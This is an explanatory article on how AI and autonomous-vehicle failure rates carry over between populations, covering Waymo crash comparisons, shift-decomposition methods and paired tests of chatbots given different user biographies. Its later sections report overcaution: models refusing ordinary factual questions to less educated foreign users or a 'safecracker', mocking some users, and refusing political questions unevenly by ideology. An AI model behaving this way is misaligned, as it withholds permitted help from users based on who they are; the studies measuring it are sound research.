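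Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities. The human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They do not account for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. They also include drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

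An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles examined whether the age of human drivers' cars explains why Waymo has fewer claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in the newest cars.

The 82% overall reduction in Waymo's surface-street results may not carry over to freeways, which have no intersections. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human figure, and leaving intersection crashes out lowers the overall reduction to about 73%. Its front-to-rear crashes are only 48% below the human figure, and crashes of this type make up about half of all police-reported crashes on freeways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this variation by comparing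 the mix of crash types instead of their rates.

Few outsiders can do such calculations for other companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile are not enough without a benchmark that matches the location and operating conditions, and for most systems even the mileage data are missing. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators note that the federal road-safety regulator requires manufacturers to report crashes but not miles driven, and ask it to collect data on mileage and road type.

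### Carrying over a rate or a comparison

Driver age changed both of Goodall's crash rates but not their ratio. Predicting how often a system will fail in a new population can therefore require different variables from predicting how it will compare with another system there.

Suppose model A is the earlier chatbot, which fails on 1% of coding requests and 6% of medical requests, and model B fails on 0.5% and 3%, respectively.

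| Request mix | Model A | Model B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% medical | 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 point |
| 40% coding, 60% medical | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 points |

We need to know the new mix of requests to predict A's new failure rate of 4%, but not to predict that A will fail twice as often as B, because A fails twice as often on each type of request. The difference between their failure rates doubles under the new mix, because B's rate is 0.5 points lower than A's in coding but 3 points lower in medicine.

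The reverse can also happen. If model C fails on 0.5% of coding requests and 5.5% of medical ones, its failure rate is half a percentage point lower than A's under either mix, but the ratio of A's rate to C's falls from 1.33 under the first mix to 1.14 under the second. The ranking can change too, since a model that fails on 3% of coding requests and 2% of medical ones is worse than A under the first mix (2.8% against 2%) and better under the second (2.4% against 4%).

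As Colnet and colleagues proved, among the variables that differ between the populations, a rate requires all those that predict the outcome, and a difference only those that modify the difference. The reason is a cancellation. Let b(x) be model A's failure probability on requests of kind x, and m(x) the amount by which the other model's probability differs from it. The other model then fails with probability b(x) + m(x). When the analyst subtracts one average from the other, b(x) cancels and only the average of m(x) remains:

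difference = average of m(x)

ratio = 1 + (average of m(x)) / (average of b(x))

If vague wording adds 2 percentage points to the failure rates of both A and B, the share of vague requests affects each model's rate but not the difference between the two rates. It does affect their ratio. If every request in the first mix became vague, the rates would rise from 2% and 1% to 4% and 3%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33.

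A ratio that is the same for every kind of request carries over without adjustment, as it did for A and B. If the ratio varies, the overall ratio is the average of the separate ratios, weighted by each type's share of A's failures. Suppose a new model halves A's failures in coding and changes nothing in medicine. Under the 80/20 mix, coding accounts for 40% of A's failures and medicine for 60%, so the overall ratio is 0.8, and the new model fails on 1.6% of requests against A's 2%. Weighting by request share would wrongly give 0.6. The analyst therefore has to know how A's failures in the target are divided among request types.

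Comparisons are not always easier to carry over than rates. Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury, per million miles, show this.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

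Waymo's crash rate varies between cities by a factor of 1.7, while its ratio to the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4 and its difference from the human rate by a factor of more than 4. Whatever makes the human rate so high in San Francisco, whether traffic, drivers or record-keeping, modifies the comparison but has little effect on Waymo's rate. Waymo's average rate in these five cities would probably predict its injury crashes in a sixth better than the local human rate reduced by 82%.

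### Which measure is most stable

Statisticians disagree about which comparison is most likely to hold in a new population. In *A new approach to effect heterogeneity for binary outcomes*, the epidemiologist Huitfeldt writes that there is no consensus on when to use differences and when to use ratios. Huitfeldt also finds Pearl and Bareinboim's approach too demanding, because it requires accounting for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. The alternative is to call an effect the same in two populations if the treatment harms the same proportion of those who would otherwise have stayed well and saves the same proportion of those who would otherwise have fallen ill.

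Colnet and colleagues discuss an example of Huitfeldt's in which some people have to play Russian roulette and researchers count deaths over the next 28 days. The game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived. In a population where 10% would have died anyway, the game raises the death rate to 25%. Where 40% would have died anyway, it raises the rate to 50%. The increase is smaller in the second population (10 percentage points instead of 15), and so is the ratio of death rates (1.25 instead of 2.5), although the game is equally dangerous in both. Only the ratio of survival rates stays the same, at five sixths.

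For treatments that only help, the same reasoning favours the ratio of bad outcomes. Data on blood-pressure drugs fit this. The drugs multiplied stroke risk by 0.6 both in people with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in people with a baseline risk of 20%, but this lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

Colnet and colleagues accept this reasoning within subgroups when a treatment only harms or only helps, but their case for the difference is more general. Among measures that can be averaged across subgroups, only the difference and its rescaled versions can separate the effect from the baseline risk both in each subgroup and in the whole population. They concede that this has limits when the outcome is a probability. For example, a 3-point reduction is impossible where only 1% of requests fail. When the effect depends on the baseline, as in Russian roulette,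 carrying over the difference again requires every shifted variable that predicts the outcome.

The two positions conflict less once the mechanism is known. A filter that catches 40% of a chatbot's bad answers cuts failures from 1% to 0.6% in coding and from 6% to 3.6% in medicine, so the ratio of failure rates is the same in both. A fault that spoils 5% of otherwise good answers raises failures to about 6% and 10.7%, and the ratio of success rates is the same in both. A new model version usually does some of both. This mixed case is the hardest in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment, and Huitfeldt acknowledges that the two proportions generally cannot be estimated without strong assumptions. A developer, however, can run both versions on the same requests, several times each if the answers vary, and count the failures the new version fixes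 and those it introduces. Doing this separately for each request type would show whether either proportion is stable enough to carry over.

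## Whether measured differences explain changed results: 680 replicated experiments

Goodall could not check the assumption that Autopilot changes crash rates by the same percentage on every road, because Tesla published no crash counts by road type. An analyst with outcomes from both populations can check such assumptions by separating the change in a rate caused by a new mix of cases from the change caused by different failure probabilities within each type of case. Researchers have done this for hundreds of psychology experiments and for models that predict employment, insurance cover and hospital readmission. For most of these experiments and models, the recorded variables did not account for the whole change.

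### Dividing a change into two parts

The chatbot failed on 2% of requests in testing and on 8% in the new country. With P for the test data and P* for the new country, the change is the sum of two parts:

mix part = sum over types of P(failure given type) × [P*(type) − P(type)]

conditional part = sum over types of [P*(failure given type) − P(failure given type)] × P*(type)

The analyst finds the mix part by keeping the old failure probabilities, 1% for coding and 6% for medicine, and changing only the shares. The rate rises from 2% to 4%, so the mix part contributes 2 points. The analyst then finds the conditional part by keeping the new shares and changing the probabilities. Coding requests now fail 2% of the time and medical requests 12%, because half of each type arrives in the second language. The conditional part therefore contributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 points. The developer could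 have forecast the mix part before release from the new shares alone, and the conditional part is the error in that forecast.

The size of each step's contribution depends on which step comes first. If the probabilities change first, at the old mix, they add 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 points, and the change of mix then adds 4. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* uses this order to divide the bias of a simulated consumer panel. Both divisions are correct. They differ because 2 of the 6 points arise only when medical requests both become more common and fail more often. A forecaster has only the old probabilities, so changing the mix first suits a forecast better.

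### The same experiment at 65 sites

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested how much of such changes recorded variables can explain. They used two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated well-known studies, such as one on whether people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 groups of participants. Together they supplied 680 studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. Sites testing the same hypothesis followed the same protocol as closely as they could, so the treatment and the measured outcome were the same everywhere. The recorded variables included participants' age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

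For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. They predicted the target site's result using all the data from the source but only the participants' characteristics from the target, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

Each prediction was a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the target's result 95% of the time if its assumptions hold. One set of intervals assumed that the two populations were identical. Two others assumed covariate shift and adjusted for the recorded characteristics. The first of these used entropy balancing, which weights the source participants so that their average characteristics match the target's. The second used a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with a model of the outcome and is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct.

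All three sets of intervals contained the target's result less often than they should have. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse than the unadjusted ones because adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably move the source's estimate closer to the target's.

Jin and colleagues cite an earlier, equally discouraging analysis of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in results between sites. They also cite a study of another multi-site dataset in which adjusted estimates were correct on average across sites. This finding is compatible with their own result. If the true effect is 2 points above the prediction at half of the sites and 2 points below it at the other half, the average error is zero, but an interval extending 1 point either side of the prediction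 never contains the true effect.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from the laboratories. Two teams following the same protocol may still differ in small ways, such as how they greet participants or how noisy the room is. A developer who runs the same chatbot in two countries has one less source of variation because the software is identical, but the users still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

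### Using visible shifts to predict hidden ones

The recorded characteristics explained little of the change in results, but Jin and colleagues found that they could still use them to estimate roughly how large the unexplained change might be. To do this, they had to measure the shift in the recorded characteristics and the unexplained shift on a common scale.

The mix part depends on how much the characteristics differ between sites and also on how strongly they affect the outcome. If age has almost no effect on the outcome, even a large difference in age produces a tiny mix part. The researchers therefore divided each shift by a standard deviation:

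conditional shift = (target average of [outcome − source prediction]) / (source standard deviation of the same quantity)

covariate shift = square root of the average, over characteristics, of (target mean − source mean)² / (source variance)

The source prediction is the average outcome in the source among people with the same characteristics. For treatment effects, the "outcome" is a quantity calculated from each participant's response and treatment group, defined so that its average equals the effect.

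Switching from percentage points to standard deviations can reverse the comparison, as it does for the chatbot. In percentage points, the conditional part is twice as large as the mix part (4 against 2). In standard deviations, the change in mix is larger. The share of medical requests rose from 20% to 60%, which is one standard deviation, since a yes/no variable with a 20% share has a standard deviation of 0.4. The conditional part of 4 points is only 0.29 standard deviations, because the gap between actual and predicted failures has a standard deviation of about 14 points in the test data.

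In the replication projects, the standardised conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites. The two shifts tended to rise together, and both were larger between American and foreign sites than between two American sites. Earlier researchers had concluded that the conditional shift was larger, but Jin and colleagues found that the pattern became clear only after proper standardisation.

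To explain it, they propose a model of random shift. Suppose that the source population consists of many small groups of equal size, each defined by recorded traits such as age and unrecorded ones such as trust in strangers. In the target population, chance has multiplied the size of each group by a separate random factor. Because the factors favour no direction, the average of every trait moves by about the same number of standard deviations, whether or not anyone recorded the trait. If δ is this typical movement, the part of the outcome that recorded traits do not explain has a typical movement of:

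δ × square root of (variance due to traits / total variance)

The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the conditional shift is typically no larger than the covariate shift. Some of the variation in outcomes is unrelated to traits, such as variation from which participants the researchers happened to assign to the treatment, and reshuffling the groups does not affect that part. The recorded traits can then be used to estimate δ, and averaging over several of them makes the estimate more stable.

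An analyst can therefore build intervals by adjusting for the recorded characteristics and then allowing for a conditional shift up to the size of the covariate shift in either direction. In most cases, these intervals contained the target's result at least 95% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the worst possible hidden shift also reached 95%, but they were much wider. When data on other hypotheses from the same sites could be used to estimate the usual ratio between the two shifts, the intervals were shorter and their coverage was still close to 95%.

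The rule gives little information about rare failures, because its bound is in standard deviations, which are large compared with the failure rate. A failure that happens 2% of the time has a standard deviation seven times that rate. In the chatbot example, the adjusted rate is 4%, the covariate shift is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 14 points, so the interval runs from 0 to about 18%. That interval contains the true 8%, but few developers would find it useful.

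Jin and colleagues limit their claim to studies like these, in which researchers tried to keep everything the same and differences arose by accident. The Pipeline project invited laboratories because they had access to people in whom the original finding should replicate, and the Many Labs sites volunteered. The rule may fail where researchers deliberately recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another, or change the experimental materials. If researchers make the recorded characteristics identical at every site, the covariate shift is zero and gives no indication of the hidden shift.

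A developer can easily create that last situation by building a test set with exactly the request mix expected after release. The measured covariate shift will then be zero, and the rule would imply that the failure rate for each type of request cannot change. Launching in a country with a new language is also a deliberate change, and it moves one hidden variable much further than chance would.

The researchers also analyzed one dataset in which the populations differed by design, with 13 groups of participants and 4 hypotheses. Adjusting for recorded characteristics again failed to explain the differences in results, and the covariate shift again exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, by a wider margin. They suggest the margin was wider because investigators who want variety choose sites that differ in visible ways, which increases the covariate shift more than the conditional shift.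 This result is reassuring for the rule, but it comes from only four hypotheses and would not help where the deliberate change is in an unrecorded variable.

Most of the replicated studies measured a treatment effect, which usually depends on fewer variables than a failure rate does. The same demographic variables may therefore explain less of a failure rate than of a treatment effect.

### Comparing only the cases that both populations share

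The division into two parts requires overlap, which the chatbot's test data lack once an analyst accounts for language. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) address this by comparing failure probabilities only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations, a method they call DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

DISDE builds an artificial mix of cases between the source and the target. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of a kind of input x in the source and the target, its share in this mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], which is zero for any input missing from either population. With request type as the only variable, the shared mix for the chatbot is 64% coding and 36% medical. The analyst then moves from source to target in three steps.

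| Step | Failure rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From the source mix to the shared mix, at the old probabilities | 2.0% to 2.8% | 0.8 points |
| From the old probabilities to the new ones, at the shared mix | 2.8% to 5.6% | 2.8 points |
| From the shared mix to the target mix, at the new probabilities | 5.6% to 8.0% | 2.4 points |

The change in mix accounts for 3.2 points and the change in probabilities for 2.8. Both figures lie between those given by the two earlier orders.

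If a developer can retrain the model, the remedy depends on which step produces a large change. A large change from moving to the shared mix means the target has more of the cases that were already hard, and reweighting the training data may help. A large change in the probabilities suggests that a variable is missing or that the developer needs new labelled data from the target. A large change from moving on to the target mix means the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so the developer should collect more of them.

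With many variables, nobody can list every kind of input and its share, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a case came from the source or the target. Cases the model can't classify confidently could have come from either population, so they get high weights.

The researchers tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. In one test, they removed education from census data and trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people are more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changed probabilities, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes of mix. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. DISDE correctly indicated a conditional shift, but it could not have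 identified education as the missing variable, which an analyst would have needed to guess from knowledge of employment.

In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, most of whom are students and therefore easy to classify. When the model was applied to the general population, its accuracy fell by about 17 points. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the loss to cases that were rare or unseen in training and almost none to changed probabilities. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Even there, DISDE attributed more of the loss to rare cases (5.2 points) than to common hard ones (2.0), so the division between these two changes in the mix of cases, which Cai and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, is only a rough guide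 to the remedy.

DISDE needs outcomes from the target population, so a developer can use it to explain a change after release but not to forecast one. It also needs the two populations to share some inputs, so it would not work if every request in the new country were in the second language and the analyst had recorded language.

### Finding the affected subgroup

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. This small average difference may not matter to most patients, but it can hide a much larger drop for one group. The paper's method, SHIFT, looks for such groups and then for the variables responsible.

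The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected by a change in the mix, and the subgroup that seems worst affected by a change in the conditional probabilities. It then tests these subgroups on the rest of the data, so that a chance pattern in the first part is unlikely to pass. If a subgroup passes, SHIFT tests whether a shift in one variable, or a small set of variables, could account for the drop.

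Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicted who had public health insurance. They had trained it on census data from Nebraska, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup containing 50.6% of the Louisiana data in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and attributed the drop to changed conditional probabilities. It identified demographic variables as a sufficient explanation.

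The researchers then compared ways of repairing the model, using a score that is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking of people by their chance of being insured. The original model scored 69.2 in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the score to 73.0, and updating only the demographic variables for the affected subgroup raised it to 74.8. The 95% ranges for the last two scores overlap considerably, so the advantage of the targeted repair is uncertain. But retraining for everyone made the model worse for some people. In the group it harmed most, the score was 41.8, compared with 66.4 after the targeted repair, though both figures are imprecise because the group was small.

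In a second case, a model that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. A change in the patient mix lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency-department visits as an explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals' data counted these visits differently. After they corrected the count, the change in the mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The shift was a recording error, like Tesla's use of two definitions of a crash, and reweighting would have treated it as a real difference between the two groups of patients.

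SHIFT flags a variable as a possible explanation unless the data show that it is inadequate. With little data, many variables would meet that standard, so someone still has to investigate the flagged ones, as Singh and colleagues did at the hospitals. The test for an affected subgroup can also miss real problems. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a conditional shift in a subgroup 56% of the time and a covariate shift 94% of the time. The better of two older methods detected them 26% and 46% of the time.

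### Images, tables and language-model tasks

Conditional shift is probably more common in some kinds of data than in others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts photographs with tables of personal data. People agree that a photograph of a bridge shows a bridge, wherever and whenever it was taken. The label depends on what is in the picture, so a change in the pictures is mostly a covariate shift. A row in a census table gives a person's age, occupation and a few other facts, but income also depends on many things the table leaves out. If these differ between states, people with identical rows will have different incomes in different states.

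Cai and colleagues' work on satellite images fits this account. They trained a model to recognise land use in images taken before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards, which covered a different mix of regions. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and they attributed all of the loss to changes in the mix. The estimated loss from changes in how land use relates to the images was −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

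The result depended on how the model represented the images. Cai and colleagues also tried a training method that pushes a model to make its representations of old and new images indistinguishable. This reduced the loss from changes in the mix to 1.7 points, but the conditional part rose to 5.3 points, and the model was no better on new images. Images with similar representations had different correct labels in the two periods. Both analyses used the same images, so the conditional shift came from a representation that had discarded relevant information.

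Zeng and colleagues used census tables to study 7,650 cases in which a model trained in one American state or district was applied to another. The models predicted income, whether a person had moved house, or public insurance cover. The researchers turned each row into text, used a language model to convert the text into numbers, and trained a small network on the result. Adjusting the network with labelled data from 32 people in the new state improved the insurance predictions by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases. The gains were larger where DISDE showed a stronger conditional shift. Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy improved these adjusted predictions by another 1.4 points on average, as one would expect if some of the missing variables concern the state's economy.

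Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks from education, finance, medicine and public policy. The drop in accuracy in the new population ranged from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. They chose only tasks with a significant drop, so the collection does not show how often accuracy falls. They write that real shifts are almost always an unknown mixture of changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them.

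Some language-model tasks resemble photographs in that the input contains nearly everything that determines whether an answer is correct. For example, graders in Brazil and Japan should mark a sorted list or a solved equation the same way.

Other tasks resemble census tables because the correct answer depends on facts about the user that the request omits. Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether mild chest pain can wait until morning, and it says yes. If that advice is dangerous for 2% of the people who ask in one country and 10% in another, where more of them have heart disease, the failure rate differs even though the question and answer are identical. Recording the full text would not explain the difference, because the text omits the user's health.

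Simulating survey respondents is an extreme case. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes research in which a language model answered political survey questions as people with given characteristics. When the researchers fitted the same statistical models to the simulated and the real answers, 48% of the estimated relationships differed significantly, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. More information about each person does not necessarily solve the problem. The paper also describes a study in which simulations built from at least 500 earlier answers per person had a correlation of only 0.20 with their actual answers. Missing variables cannot fully explain this, so the models probably also misjudge how people with known characteristics respond.

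Research on real chatbot requests has mostly not separated covariate shift from conditional shift. Seegmiller and Preum trained small language models on one group of users' prompts and tested them on another group's. These models lost 88% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on prompts from the group being tested. Seegmiller and Preum describe the difference as covariate shift. But the training answers came from several OpenAI models, and if the groups used different ones, similar prompts would have had different answers in the training data, which is a conditional shift. The comparisons also measure the effect of training data, not how often a finished model fails for new users.

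Even for tasks that resemble photographs, a developer who records only the type and language of each request is left with tabular data that omits length, difficulty and clarity. The developer then has to measure these variables or set a bound on how much they could matter.

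## The same question asked by users with different traits

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer can test whether a user's traits change its failure rate, even with no data from the target population. The developer asks the same questions twice, changing only what the chatbot is told about the user, and compares the failures. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this for education, command of English and country in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. Poole-Dayan presented the study at the AAAI conference in 2026, but it covers GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have overtaken, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers have tried the same idea on newer models.

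### Invented users and three older models

The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, all multiple-choice. They preceded each question with a short biography of an invented user, such as a neuroscientist from Boston or a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and spent his days fishing. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

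One experiment used four biographies to separate the effects of education and country. Within each country, the more and less educated users had the same hobbies and wrote in nearly the same way. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered incorrectly or refused.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
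|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 5.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 21.8% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 3.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 19.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 11.3% | 32.6% | 25.7% | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 55.9% | 51.5% | 54.4% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

For Claude 3 Opus, a user's country and education had a much larger effect together than separately. On SciQ, less education added 2.4 points to the American user's failure rate and 25.5 points to the Iranian user's. GPT-4's failure rate hardly changed.

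Llama 3-8B's results show a weakness in using no biography as the control. On SciQ its failure rate rose by at least 11.7 points with every biography, so most of the increase came from adding a biography rather than from the user's education. The less educated American got better answers than the more educated one. Comparing two biographies that differ in a single trait avoids this problem, but each cell here uses only one biography, so incidental wording could still explain some of the differences.

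The researchers also counted refusals separately and averaged them over both sets of questions. These figures come from a different group of biographies, in which the foreign users wrote in non-native English.

| Share of questions refused | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
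| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude 3 Opus refused to tell a less educated foreign user which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, but gave the other users the correct answer. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its replies to less educated users and under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones.

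### Why the question has to stay the same

Usage logs can show a gap between two groups even when there is no effect modifier. Take the earlier failure rates of 1% in coding and 6% in medicine. If native speakers send 80% coding requests and non-native speakers send 40%, with the rest medical, their overall failure rates will be 2% and 4%. A real effect can also produce no gap. If non-native speakers fail twice as often in coding but ask only about coding, their failure rate is 2%, the same as native speakers'.

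Comparing the groups within each request type helps, but the types may be too coarse, as they were when "medical" covered both dosage lookups and triage questions. Asking identical questions removes the problem, because both groups then have exactly the same mix. What remains is the trait's effect within a request type:

effect of the trait = P(failure given type, trait) − P(failure given type, no trait)

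The design misses cases where a user's traits change which answer is correct. SciQ and TruthfulQA have the same correct answers for everyone, so they could not reveal a failure like telling a British user to dial 911.

### Tests on newer models

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on factual questions from five collections, adding descriptions of the user before the questions. When the description had nothing to do with the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's failure rate on trivia questions rose from 12.4% to 40.0%. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 7.2% to 7.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's did not change. But all three did worse on biomedical research questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate rose from 46.9% to 55.9%. One model refused to tell a user described as a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli. In 868 of 2,000 cases where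 the description changed whether the answer was correct, the model said it lacked the knowledge.

These tests already included an instruction to answer objectively, because the researchers had found that it reduced the effect. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) goes further and removes irrelevant details about the user before the model answers. If this works, the trait becomes a mix variable instead of an effect modifier.

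*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 with political survey questions and 2,700 user profiles. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from users described as conservative, 16.2% from liberals and 11.9% from users with neutral views. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% overall, and no trait changed its refusal rate by 5 percentage points or more. As in the older study, the effect depended heavily on the model. These refusals are less clearly failures, because some people would prefer a chatbot to stay out of arguments such as the one over abortion, where 72% of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies were refusals.

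Users more often show how well they know English by how they write than by saying so. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the instructions for translation tasks but not to the text being translated. Spelling errors did the most harm, mainly because they made models ignore instructions and, for example, translate into the wrong language. Simplified phrasing typical of second-language speakers did little harm. Switching between equally correct instructions affected the results more than most errors did.

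Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, reached a partly similar result with 34 open-weight models. They took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a language model translate each into English at several levels of skill. Improving one aspect of the English by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answers by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, compared with about 0.21 points for using a model ten times larger. The development of ideas, and spelling and punctuation, mattered more than grammar or vocabulary. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human scores, so small differences between aspects of English are uncertain.

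Voice systems can also hear the user's accent. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that gpt-realtime-2 failed on 6.2% of spoken questions from speakers with a General American accent and 11.9% of those from speakers with a Mandarin accent. For gemini-3.1-flash-live, the rates were 5.4% and 10.2%.

Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can also receive information that a user has not mentioned in the current one. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models identical emotional scenarios with different stored user profiles, and several strong models interpreted the scenarios more accurately for advantaged users. When *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) added a stored memory that pointed to a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18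 models on cases where stored beliefs might bias an answer, and the median failure rate was 97%. They had searched for cases that made models fail, so this rate does not show how often models fail in everyday use.

### Analysing the pairs

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot the same 1,000 questions twice, once with a sentence saying that the user has little schooling and once with a matching sentence saying that the user is well educated. The results fall into four groups.

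| | Correct without the trait | Fails without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the trait | 885 | 15 |
| Fails with the trait | 40 | 60 |

The chatbot fails on 100 questions with the trait and 75 without it, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, uses only the 55 questions on which the result changed. If the trait had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

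(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 25² / 55 ≈ 11.4

If there were no real effect, 5% of such experiments would produce a value of 3.84 or more by chance, and fewer than 0.1% would produce a value as large as the one observed. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 1.1 to 3.9 points.

An unpaired comparison of 100 failures with 75 would give a statistic of 3.9, which barely passes the 5% threshold. It counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise, although both conditions used the same questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used this kind of test, so they may have missed some smaller effects. Pairing requires a record of which answer belongs to which question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its stored results lacked this link, which ruled out McNemar's test.

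The developer should decide how to count refusals before the test begins. If the developer drops refused questions, and the chatbot refuses users with the trait more often, the remaining pairs are no longer a fair sample. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues lost about a fifth of Claude Haiku 5.5's pairs to refusals when they compared the opinions it gave to liberals and conservatives. The measured gap between the two groups was 0.58 points on a five-point scale, but under the least favourable assumption about the missing answers it would have been slightly below zero. A developer who counts every refusal as a failure, or every justified refusal as a success, keeps all 1,000 pairs.

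A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If it fails on a question half the time whether or not the user has the trait, then asking once with the trait and once without will produce one right and one wrong answer half the time by chance. These changes go equally often in both directions, so they do not bias the average difference in failure rates, but they make a real effect harder to detect and make it hard to tell which questions the trait affects. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compares four models on 433 questions in Persian and English. The average difference between languages was between −0.2 and 2.5 points, but many individual answers changed, in both directions. Some of those changes could be chance, and others could be real effects that cancel out.

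To separate these, the developer can ask each question several times in each condition and compare the share of failures question by question. Five answers to one question still count as one question in the analysis, because they share its difficulty. The number of repeats needed depends on the model. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models identical prompts five times, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers switched sides on a political issue for at most 1.3% of prompts, and Qwen 3.6 27B's for up to 17.4%.

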